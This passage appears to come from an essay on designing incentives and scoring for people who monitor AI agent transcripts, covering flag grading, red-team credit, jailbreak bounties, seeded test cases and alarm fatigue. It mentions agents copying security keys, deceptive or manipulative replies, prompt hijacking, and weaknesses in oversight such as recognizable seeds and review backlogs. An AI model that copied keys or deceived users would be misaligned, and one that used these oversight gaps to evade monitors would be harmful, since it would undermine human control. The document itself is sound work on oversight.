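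The hunch about security keys is harder to grade. The threshold is only 0.1%, so even a weak suspicion should count, but the flag still needs some evidence. Otherwise, anyone could justify a flag by imagining a catastrophe. If one session in 100,000 involves stolen keys, reaching the threshold takes evidence about 100 times as likely in a session with stolen keys as in one without. An experienced monitor's unease might be that informative, but the grader can't tell from this record.

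The grader can send the flag back to the monitor with one question: where in the transcript did it start to seem off? She has to answer before she hears the verdict, and triage should look at the flag in the meantime. Suppose she answers that the agent had finished its task and then listed the server's environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords. She remembers another agent doing the same before it copied a key. The grader now puts the chance at 0.5%, so the flag is sound and its total rises to 6.

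An overseer can rely on trained recognition. She doesn't have to explain why a step looks wrong, but she does have to point to it. If the grader sees nothing unusual there, a second experienced overseer can read the same transcript without knowing which step she picked. If he picks it too, that is some evidence that she noticed something real.

Jafari and colleagues give reasons to accept recognition and reasons to check it. The psychiatrists judged the overall risk of a response instead of weighing each factor separately, so an employer who demands itemized reasons may be asking experts to describe something they don't do. But experience had not made the psychiatrists' intuitions agree. Each had a coherent approach, and these approaches led to different ratings of the same responses.

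### Red-teamers and searches that find nothing

A red-teamer who earns credit only for finding failures will avoid the systems that are hardest to break. Her employer also loses information, because a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence that a system is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 17% if her search would have found the flaw 80% of the time, but only to 44% if it would have found the flaw 20% of the time.

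Credit should therefore depend on how likely the search was to succeed. Before starting, the red-teamer can record which behavior she is looking for, which situations she will try and what would count as a failure. Afterwards, she can add the number of runs and the logs. If runs are independent, an agent that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 runs, so 300 clean runs make a rate that high unlikely. This assumes the agent doesn't recognize the test. She can also try her method on an older model with a known flaw of the same kind. If the method misses that flaw, the clean result on the new model deserves little credit.

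AI companies' bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, are a poor guide to grading soundness because they mostly reward verified results. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past a model's safeguards on many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but it announced no reward for a careful search that fails.

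The programs can also be strict about whether a problem is reproducible. Under the rules of Anthropic's security bounty from May 2026, a report earns nothing if it lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Researchers must supply a working proof, and when several people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid. That program covers infrastructure and code but not what models say. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers the behavior of AI agents. If a researcher hijacks an agent with text planted by a third party, the attack has to work at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek, the program pays up to $7,500 for severe issues that researchers can reproduce consistently.

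These terms make sense for outsiders, because a company can't see how hard they searched and anyone can claim to have looked and found nothing. But a company can log its own employees' sessions, and those logs are better evidence of their work than the result is. Applying the 50% rule to staff would be a mistake, because a red-teamer who discovered an agent that misuses a password in 5% of runs would get nothing, even though the agent would misuse it about 50,000 times in a million sessions.

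Paying only the first finder also makes pay depend more on luck, since the second finder may have done equally good work. The second report also adds information, because two independent discoveries suggest that the flaw is easy to find.

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google pays bonuses for novelty and report quality, which can raise the top payment from $20,000 to $30,000. A researcher presumably still has to find a flaw to get the bonus.

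### A one-minute form for monitors

A monitor who reads transcripts all day doesn't have time to write much about each suspicion, so his form could have four fields. He clicks on the suspicious step, picks the kind of misbehavior from a list, picks a probability band and types a sentence about what looks wrong, with an innocent explanation if one comes to mind. The software saves the transcript as he saw it and fills in the severity.

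Unpaid writing time raises a monitor's threshold, but a single minute raises it only slightly. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) paid contractors $35 an hour, about 58 cents a minute, to grade documents in their own academic subjects. At that rate, with the earlier reward of $190 and deduction of $10, an unpaid minute raises the threshold from 5% to 5.3%.

If triage keeps the flag open, the employer can give the monitor paid time to write a fuller account before the monitor hears what investigators have found. Graders should not mark down the original flag for being short. On a one-minute form, naming a plausible innocent explanation should earn full points even if the monitor hasn't checked it.

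Grading every flag would take too long on a busy team. A random sample of perhaps ten flags per monitor each month would be enough for useful feedback, though not for fine comparisons between monitors.

### Annotators who disagree with the majority

Employers rarely grade an annotator's reasons. They more often compare her labels with other people's, assuming that someone who often disagrees "may be confused or unreliable", as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) puts it.

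Some projects pay annotators for agreeing with each other. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CMHG*, had annotators score how well headlines matched articles in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian. An annotator earned 0.25 yuan for siding with the majority and another 0.25 for also scoring within 1.5 points of the average on a seven-point scale. The researchers discarded labels that differed too much from the majority.

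This can make silence the better choice even for an annotator who is certain. Suppose she and two others label a transcript containing a subtle deception, and each of the others has a 30% chance of noticing it. She will be in the majority 91% of the time if she stays silent, but only 51% of the time if she flags it, because at least one of the others must flag it too.

Disagreement is also a poor sign of carelessness. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social media posts, each labeled by three annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used to train models. They had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the researchers could compare what each had noticed. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had highlighted mostly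 the same words.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these annotators saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds, though with three labels per post they could not rule out some careless mistakes. If they are right, paying for agreement punishes annotators for their thresholds, when the employer could tell everyone which one to use.

Scoring annotators against reference labels, which experts or researchers have settled in advance, avoids rewarding them for following the crowd. But the labels can be wrong, and the penalties for failing to match them can be severe. In *MultiProSE* (2025), a project labeling Arabic texts for propaganda and emotion, an annotator whose trust score fell below 70% lost all her work. Safety labels are less settled than such a cutoff implies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the AI models it tested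 as annotators disagreed on the safety labels for 10–20% of samples. An employer should therefore score annotators only on cases where someone has established the facts, such as a recorded incident, and not on cases where experts merely voted.

Having an expert check each annotator's work takes a surprising amount of effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examined data in which people choose the better of two AI responses. On three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items to tell careful annotators from careless ones reliably, because many of the choices were close. They suggest showing annotators some items twice instead. In their model, an annotator labels a share η of the items carefully and guesses the rest, and her two labels match with probability

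1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful matches herself 95% of the time, and someone who is careful with 80% of the items does so 86% of the time. This measures care without punishing an unusual opinion. It does not measure accuracy, since an annotator who labels everything acceptable is perfectly consistent.

A better response to a lone flag is to read it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected ratings of AI-generated images, used automatic checks to find possibly careless raters, followed by a manual review of their answers. A rater's work could be kept if the comments were substantive. The study also looked at raters who chose "not harmful" unusually often, which makes sense because such raters can pass many checks without paying attention. In *HippoCamp* (2026), conflicting labels went to another reviewer, who checked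 the source files instead of counting votes.

Asking annotators to settle the matter among themselves is riskier. A Guardian report reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes meetings where people rating Google's AI products had to resolve their differences. One rater said that in practice, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. An annotator who raises a lone flag should only have to convince a separate reviewer.

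Removing people who disagree may have little effect on an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, restoring the one excluded annotator's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. But when misbehavior is rare, removing the one dissenting label may remove the only correct one.

### When graders make mistakes

Graders will disagree, and a rubric may not prevent this. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists with similar training used a calibrated rubric to rate 360 responses on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. Some were also consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

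People seem to agree more on narrower questions. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), annotators decided which kind of harmful behavior, if any, each sentence of an AI model's written reasoning showed. Two groups reached 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. These annotators had passed a screening test that a third of candidates failed. In *ADRA-Bank* (2025), experts preparing material for testing AI research assistants agreed on 96% of items after practicing on the same papers and reviewing one another's work. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a grader can probably answer "Does the flag point to a specific step?" more consistently than "How good is the reasoning?"

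Employers will find little published guidance on training graders. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine how papers on language technology described 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers mentioned training annotators for only 18.7% of the tasks, though some researchers may have trained people without reporting it.

An employer can have two people grade a random tenth of the flags and discuss their differences, as the *HarmThoughts* annotators did to refine their definitions. Assigning flags to graders at random also helps, because an overseer whose flags always go to the same harsh grader will keep getting grades that are too low, no matter how many flags are graded.

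Some grading mistakes are worse than others. In *Loss averse agents and lenient supervisors in performance appraisal*, Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) compared failing to reward people who deserve it with rewarding people who don't. They gave 84 people, mostly students, the dull task of counting digits for 40 minutes. Reaching a personal target earned €6.60 on top of base pay of either €0 or €5.28.

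Each participant decided whether to work under three contracts, and the researchers then carried out one at random. The fair contract made no mistakes. Under the severe contract, people who reached the target had an 80% chance of not getting the reward. Under the lenient contract, people who did no work had an 80% chance of getting it anyway. Working raised a person's expected pay by €1.32 under both flawed contracts, so someone who cared only about average pay and effort would treat them alike. The shares who chose to work were:

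| | Fair | Severe | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base pay | 82.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Base pay of €5.28 | 90.9% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

Overall, severe mistakes reduced the share who worked by about 43 percentage points and lenient ones by about 20. Marchegiani and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, since working and then missing an expected reward feels like a loss. They note that people may also have wanted to avoid regretting wasted effort.

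For flags, this supports giving the overseer the benefit of the doubt in close cases. If one grader puts the probability just above the threshold and another just below it, the flag should count as sound. The experiment doesn't support rewarding careless flags, because it gave undeserved rewards to people who did nothing, whereas a careless flag also takes up an investigator's time. The mistakes in the experiment were also made by a computer program, at a far higher rate than a competent grader would make them. People may react more strongly to a supervisor who treats them unfairly than to a program.

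Overseers also need a way to appeal their grades. A new grader can score the locked record without seeing the first grade or the verdict, and the overseer can point out visible evidence that the first grader overlooked. Overseers should have to appeal before they learn the verdict. Otherwise, they will mostly appeal low grades on flags that investigators confirmed, and luck will influence the grades again.

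## Scoring an overseer's record over many cases

A long record of results can expose an overseer who writes persuasive flags but has little skill. Most records are too short to do this. Suppose investigators confirm 5% of sound flags about some rare kind of misbehavior. An overseer who raises 20 such flags has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting no confirmations. She would have to raise 59 before that chance fell below 5%.

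Comparing two overseers takes far more flags. If investigators would in the long run confirm a share *p*₁ of one overseer's flags and *p*₂ of the other's, the employer needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

flags from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 5% and 10%, that is about 430 flags each. An overseer who raises ten a week would need ten months, and by then the models and the guidelines will probably have changed. A quarterly ranking by confirmed findings would mostly reflect luck, even if everyone had the same queue.

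### Separating skill from threshold

Seeded cases give an employer more information per case, because it knows every answer and can decide how many bad transcripts an overseer sees. Let *H* be her hit rate, the share of bad seeds she flags, and *F* her false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable seeds she flags. The function *z*, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. Her sensitivity *d′* and her criterion *c* are then

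*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d′* means a sharper eye, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to flag.

The table compares an eager monitor with a reserved one. The last three rows assume that 200 of 10,000 ordinary transcripts are bad and that investigators are always right.

| | Eager monitor | Reserved monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.5% |
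| *d′* | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| *c* | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| Bad transcripts caught | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms | 980 | 147 |
| Confirmation rate | 14% | 40% |

A ranking by confirmation rate would put the reserved monitor far ahead, although he misses half of the misbehavior and has almost the same *d′* as the other monitor. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wasted check, as in the earlier examples, his errors are as bad as 2,047 wasted checks and hers are as bad as 1,740. His errors would be less harmful than hers only if a miss were less than about 14 times as bad as a wasted check.

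The employer can also calculate which criterion it wants. In the bell-curve model, the best *c* is the natural logarithm of the required strength of evidence, divided by *d′*. With a 2% base rate and a 5% threshold, the required strength is 2.6, so the best *c* is ln(2.6)/2.12, or 0.45. The eager monitor flags slightly too readily and the reserved one far too rarely. The reserved monitor needs to be told that weaker suspicions are welcome, and perhaps needs a smaller deduction for false alarms, rather than a course in recognizing misbehavior. A monitor with a low *d′* needs training or fuller logs, which a change in her pay for flags will not provide.

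Unfortunately, *d′* is not fully independent of the threshold. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners inspect 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. When they told the screeners to flag more readily, *d′* fell, as if the screeners had become less perceptive. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, so the evidence varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend that researchers also calculate

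*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

where *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. They estimated *s* at 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners.

Misbehavior in transcripts surely varies in difficulty too. If *s* is also 0.5 there, the eager monitor scores 1.88 and the reserved one 1.37, so the eager monitor may be the more perceptive one after all. Nobody seems to have measured *s* for transcripts, but an employer whose overseers state probabilities can estimate it from seeds by treating each probability band as a separate threshold. Until it has that estimate, it should be wary of comparing the *d′* of people with very different thresholds.

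Perfect scores need an adjustment because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common rule, which Caruso and colleagues used in their review, replaces a perfect hit rate with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of bad cases. A monitor who catches all 20 bad seeds then counts as catching 97.5% of them.

### Scoring stated probabilities

When an overseer attaches a probability to each flag, the employer can use the Brier score, as the forecasting tournament did. Without the tournament's factor of two, the score for one flag is

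(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability she stated and *o* is 1 for a confirmed flag and 0 for a refuted one. The employer averages this over all her flags, and lower is better.

Suppose investigators confirm four of an overseer's 40 flags. If she gave each flag a 10% chance of being confirmed, she scores (4 × 0.9² + 36 × 0.1²)/40, or 0.09. If she gave each a 90% chance, she scores 0.73. The confirmation rate is 10% either way, but only the 10% estimates would have given investigators an accurate idea of how many flags they would confirm.

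The score rewards honesty because of how it behaves on average. If she believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She controls only the first term, which is smallest when she states what she believes. The second term depends on how uncertain the case is. It is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.09 for a 10% suspicion, so a monitor with a queue of toss-ups will score worse than an equally good colleague with easier cases. It is fairer to compare her score with the one she would have received by giving every flag a probability equal to her queue's average confirmation rate.

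The overseer who put all 40 flags at 10% only matches that baseline. She is perfectly calibrated, but investigators can't tell from her numbers which flag to open first. A colleague would score 0.06 if he put ten of the same flags at 40%, including the four that investigators confirmed, and the other thirty at 1%. Establishing calibration also takes many flags, since four confirmations in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%.

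The Brier score penalizes errors too lightly for the rarest and worst kinds of misbehavior. If the true chance is 1% and an overseer says 0.1%, her expected score gets worse by less than 1%. Her expected logarithmic score, which uses −ln of the probability she gave to whatever happened, would get worse by about 25%. But the logarithmic penalty is infinite if she says 0% and is wrong, so the software needs a lowest permitted answer. Even then, a single surprise can dominate her record.

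Either score measures how well overseers predict the verdict, which may differ from the truth. If investigators can prove only half of the real cases, an overseer who believes a flag has a 10% chance of being right will score best by saying 5%. The employer should therefore score only flags that investigators have examined thoroughly and resolved.

### Checking cases nobody flagged

A Brier score that covers only flags rewards overseers for withholding them. Suppose an overseer has ten suspicions that she puts at 95% and forty that she puts at 10%. If she flags all fifty, her expected score is about 0.08. If she flags only the first ten, it improves to just under 0.05, but the organization never hears about the other forty, of which about four are real.

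The employer can prevent this by also scoring the cases she let pass, counting silence as a stated probability close to zero. If she has a 10% suspicion, her expected score on that case is about 0.10 if she keeps quiet and 0.09 if she states it honestly. Lower scores are better, so she now does slightly better by speaking up.

Random checks of unflagged transcripts find few misses when misbehavior is rare, so investigators should sample suspicious transcripts more heavily and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose an overseer leaves 9,000 transcripts unflagged, and an AI monitor finds 500 of them suspicious. Investigators check a random half of those 500 and a random 1% of the other 8,500. Each miss they find in the suspicious group counts as two, and each miss in the rest counts as 100. If they find 12 misses in the suspicious group and none elsewhere, they estimate that the overseer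 missed 24 in total.

The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise. Finding no misses among 85 transcripts is still consistent with nearly 300 in the other 8,500. If the overseer and the AI monitor overlook the same kind of misbehavior, this sample will probably not reveal it. Seeds of that kind would reveal it, but only if someone thinks to make them.

### What seeding has done in airports and clinics

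Airports use software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images and records whether the screener reacts to each one, a practice called *threat image projection*. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners for their scores.

The largest study of these scores, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers almost 1.2 million seeds and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals require at least 0.8, which took 214 seeds on average, and preferably 0.9,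 which took 481.

An annotator who labels 1,000 outputs a week, 2% of them seeds, would reach 214 seeds in 11 weeks. A monitor who reads 50 long transcripts a week would need about four years. Raising the share of seeds to 10% would cut that to ten months but take up a tenth of the monitor's reading time. The figure of 214 comes from X-ray images, and transcripts may well require more or fewer seeds.

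With a short record, an employer should assume that an extreme score is partly luck. A standard correction is

best estimate = reliability × own score + (1 − reliability) × team average

Suppose the team catches 80% of seeds and one monitor catches 60%. If the monitor's score has a reliability of 0.7 after 100 seeds, the best estimate of their true hit rate is 66%. After only 20 seeds, the reliability would be about 0.32 and the best estimate 74%, which is weak grounds for retraining the monitor.

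Seed scores also predicted performance on more realistic tests. At the same airport, testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose seed score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a larger share of seeds than of real items, so a monitor who finds 90% of seeds should not expect to find 90% of real misbehavior.

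Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as oversized liquids. A screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect seed score, so an employer who uses the airports' method needs acceptable seeds as well as bad ones. When misbehavior is rare, the employer can also estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary work, by dividing the number of refuted flags by the number of transcripts read. For the eager monitor, that gives 980 out of 10,000, or 9.8%, close to the true rate of 10%.

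Incomplete records are another problem. In 2016, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the airport screening agency make sure airports submitted complete seed results to its national database.

Seeds measure performance and may also improve it by making targets less rare. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They detected a higher proportion of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where weapons were rare again.

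The medical evidence is less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated two screening systems. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person reads each image and spends the time saved on extra images that always contain a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more of the blurred spots resembling tumors with the extra images, but false alarms nearly tripled and *d′* stayed about the same. Chen and Howe said they could not recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment. Chen and Howe also cite studies of newly trained airport screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, in which bursts of frequent targets did improve *d′*.

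An employer can therefore expect seeds to make overseers flag more readily, but not necessarily more accurately. Seeds probably cause fewer extra false alarms when they make up 2% or 3% of the work than when they make up 40%.

Testing overseers separately on a batch full of misbehavior would be simpler than seeding, but would overstate how well they do at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when 1% of cases had cancer and clinicians believed they were doing their real job, they missed cancers that they found in an experiment where half of the cases had cancer.

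Seeds also distort the probabilities that overseers state. Suppose one ordinary transcript in 1,000 is bad, and the employer adds enough bad seeds to make up 2% of the queue. Evidence that would justify a 5% suspicion without seeds now justifies about 53%, because most of the bad transcripts in the queue are seeds. The employer can avoid this by asking overseers how likely misbehavior is if the transcript is not a seed, and by leaving seeds out of the Brier score. An overseer then has no reason to raise her probabilities to account for seeds.

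### Seeds that look like seeds

Seeds work only if overseers can't recognize them, and airports have had trouble with this. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 34% unrealistic, because the image had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. The share was 8% for items projected into a bag and 65% for items projected onto loose things in a tray.

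The raters may also have missed some flaws, because they could report only what they consciously noticed, and screeners rarely see a real bomb to compare with. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the images in cluttered bags but still putting some in trays, since screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

A seeded transcript can be recognizable in similar ways. If someone inserts a bad step into a real session, the style may change for a few lines, or later steps may not reflect the inserted one. An employer could mix seeds with real confirmed incidents and ask a few experienced overseers, whose own records don't depend on the seeds, to tell them apart. If they do better than chance, the seeds need to be more realistic. Comparing seeds with ordinary transcripts would be a poor test, because the misbehavior alone would set them apart.

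Realistic seeds stop working once people remember them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 projected images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% a year. Over the four years, the average hit rate rose and screeners' scores became harder to tell apart, so the number of seeds needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled or just learned the images, but the data don't show which. The study recommends replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

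Crowdsourcing platforms have had the same problem with small pools of test questions, which workers start to recognize and flag. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That would be 100 seeds for 10,000 labels, which is also the airport's minimum, but only 20 for 400.

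In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer to a good test question must be certain and that the question must have the same format as ordinary ones. In an experiment with 90 annotators who compared AI responses, they tried both obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, and ordinary-looking comparisons for which an AI model was confident of the answer. Results on the ordinary-looking comparisons better predicted how accurately people did the rest of the work.

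If seeds are the cases an AI model is most confident about, they will tend to be easy. Every overseer will pass them, so they won't show who can catch subtle misbehavior. A seed's answer should be certain because someone knows the facts, for example because the employer staged the behavior or fully investigated the incident, and not because it is obvious from the transcript.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also modeled annotators who earn a bonus for passing a test. As the number of test questions grows, a careful annotator becomes almost sure to pass, so she can put in a little less effort and still expect the bonus. In the model, quadrupling the number of questions only slightly more than halves the variance in who gets the bonus. The variance would fall much faster if effort stayed fixed. An employer should therefore not expect a pass mark to work perfectly just because the test has many questions.

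Seeding may also make overseers trust their employer less. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) draws on two years of observing security staff at an Italian airport. One change involving threat image projection had unplanned effects, and Bassetti argues that such effects can escalate workers' resistance. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to take their scores more seriously if fewer images look fake.

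An employer can tell overseers that seeds exist, roughly how common they are and what the scores affect. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew they were being tested with projected images, and Chen and Howe told participants about the extra images because a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The employer can then reveal the individual seeds in a weekly summary, which should give misses and false alarms their true weight. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag far too readily.

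Software should also intercept flags on seeds before they reach investigators, but this carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no projection. Airports counter this by having testers carry real items through screening. An employer could likewise occasionally stage an incident with a live agent in a sealed-off environment and let the flag go through both triage and investigation.

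### When nobody knows the answer

Sometimes nobody can establish whether a flag was correct. For example, investigators may never agree on whether an agent's flattering reply was manipulative. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules for such cases that score each person's report against other people's reports. The simplest rule pays two monitors when their reports on the same transcript match. This can reward monitors for staying silent, since two monitors who flag nothing always match. Paying annotators a bonus for siding with the majority can create the same problem.

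More refined rules subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

reward = (1 if the reports match, otherwise 0) − (chance of a match on unrelated transcripts)

Two monitors who pass everything now earn nothing, but they can still do well without reading the transcripts. Suppose both are like the eager monitor and make their mistakes independently. Each flags 11.4% of transcripts, so their reports on unrelated transcripts would match 79.8% of the time. When both read the same transcript carefully, they match 81.7% of the time and earn the difference, about 0.02 per transcript. If both instead flag the longest 11.4% of transcripts, they always match and earn 0.20.

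Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. For any rule that uses only people's reports and works without advance knowledge of how the evidence is distributed, there are situations in which everyone is better off relying on an easy cue. In their main example, students grading one another's essays could all go by length or grammar instead of content. Monitors would not have to conspire to do the same, as long as each expects the others to do it. People reported honestly in several of the experiments the paper reviews, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

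Their alternative is to have a trusted evaluator check a random share of cases. On those, pay depends on agreement with the evaluator, and on all the others it is flat. Careful reading is worthwhile when

(share checked) × (extra reward that careful reading earns on a checked case) > (cost of careful reading)

where the extra reward is relative to the best shortcut. If careful reading costs a monitor $5 worth of effort and earns $50 more on a checked case, the employer has to check just over 10% of cases.

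Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly natural assumptions, using peer prediction on the unchecked cases never reduces the number of checks needed, and can increase it, for any of the general-purpose rules they examined. When everyone else uses the low-effort cue, peer prediction rewards a monitor for using it too, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. With flat pay, what her colleagues do makes no difference to her. Leyton-Brown and Wright had already used a system of this kind to grade work in a large university class for three years, and found that it worked well.

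When misbehavior is rare, random checks give overseers almost no extra reward for reading carefully. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehavior, someone who calls every transcript acceptable will agree with the evaluator on about 999 of 1,000 checks. The employer would do better to check seeds and transcripts that an AI monitor rates as suspicious, mixed with enough ordinary ones that overseers can't tell which cases will count.

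The evaluator's judgments may be noisy, but Gao and colleagues assume they are not biased. An evaluator who always excuses flattery would teach every overseer to excuse it. For disputed kinds of misbehavior, the employer could have two experienced people read each checked case separately, with fuller logs and more time than the overseer had, and leave the case out of the overseer's record if the two disagree.

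## Preventing alarm fatigue in the people who receive flags

If overseers follow a 5% threshold, most of their flags will be false alarms, even when every flag is sound. People who keep receiving false alarms tend to develop *alarm fatigue*: they respond to new alarms more slowly, less carefully or not at all. This can undo whatever an employer gained by encouraging overseers to speak up, because a flag does no good if nobody reads it properly.

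Part of the problem is what investigators come to expect. Suppose an investigator thinks 20% of flags are real, and believes this about as firmly as if she had already seen 4 confirmed flags out of 20. If she then checks *n* more flags and confirms *k* of them, a standard way to update her estimate is

(4 + *k*) / (20 + *n*)

After 30 false alarms in a row, her estimate reasonably falls to 4/50, or 8%. That is still above the organization's 5% threshold, so she should check the next flag as carefully as the first. She would be showing alarm fatigue if she dismissed it as though her estimate were zero.

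The other part is workload, since a long queue leaves less time for each check. Hurried investigators miss real misbehavior and record those flags as false alarms, so they expect even less of later flags. Suppose 20 of 200 flags are right, and a full check proves 90% of the real cases while a hurried one proves 60%. The confirmation rate drops from 9% to 6%, although the flags are as good as before. This also gives overseers who are paid for confirmed findings a reason to flag less.

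### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Suppose a company receives 200 flags a day and each takes 15 minutes to check. That is 50 hours of work. If its reviewers have 30 hours between them, they can check 120 flags, and the other 80 join a backlog. If they always take the oldest flag first, the delays grow like this:

| After this many working days | Flags in the backlog | Wait for a new flag, in working days |
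|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 400 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 4,800 | 40 |

Suppose also that two of each day's flags concern something severe, such as an agent copying security keys. After 20 working days, the backlog will include about 16 severe cases, and a new one will wait more than two and a half weeks.

Reviewers could take the newest flags first instead. They would reach some severe cases on the day they arrive but never get to 40% of the flags, including about four severe cases a week. Or they could cut each check to nine minutes and clear the queue every day. If hurried checks catch 60% of severe cases, reviewers would again miss about four a week, compared with one a week if they had time for full checks. Shortening the checks is probably the most dangerous option, because a manager who sees an empty queue will think everything is fine.

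*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys research on the teams that watch companies' networks for attacks. It defines the *uninvestigated rate* as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and treats a rate higher than the site can tolerate as a sign of alert fatigue. In the example, the rate is 40%. An employer should also track the minutes spent on each check, because reviewers can bring the uninvestigated rate to zero by rushing, which doesn't fix alert fatigue.

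### Experiments and hospital alarms

In a series of laboratory experiments published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a false alarm changed people's fear of the next threat. He started with simple threats and gradually added complications, such as protective behavior and other tasks. For an investigator reading a transcript at a desk, fear probably matters less than whether they respond at all.

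Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

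Matching the share of flags checked to the share that are right can lead to much larger losses than checking every flag. Suppose each flag has a 25% chance of being right, a wasted check counts as a loss of 1, and a missed case counts as a loss of 19. Checking every flag gives an average loss of 0.75 per flag. Checking a random quarter of them wastes fewer checks but misses three-quarters of the real cases, so the average loss rises to 3.75 per flag, five times as much.

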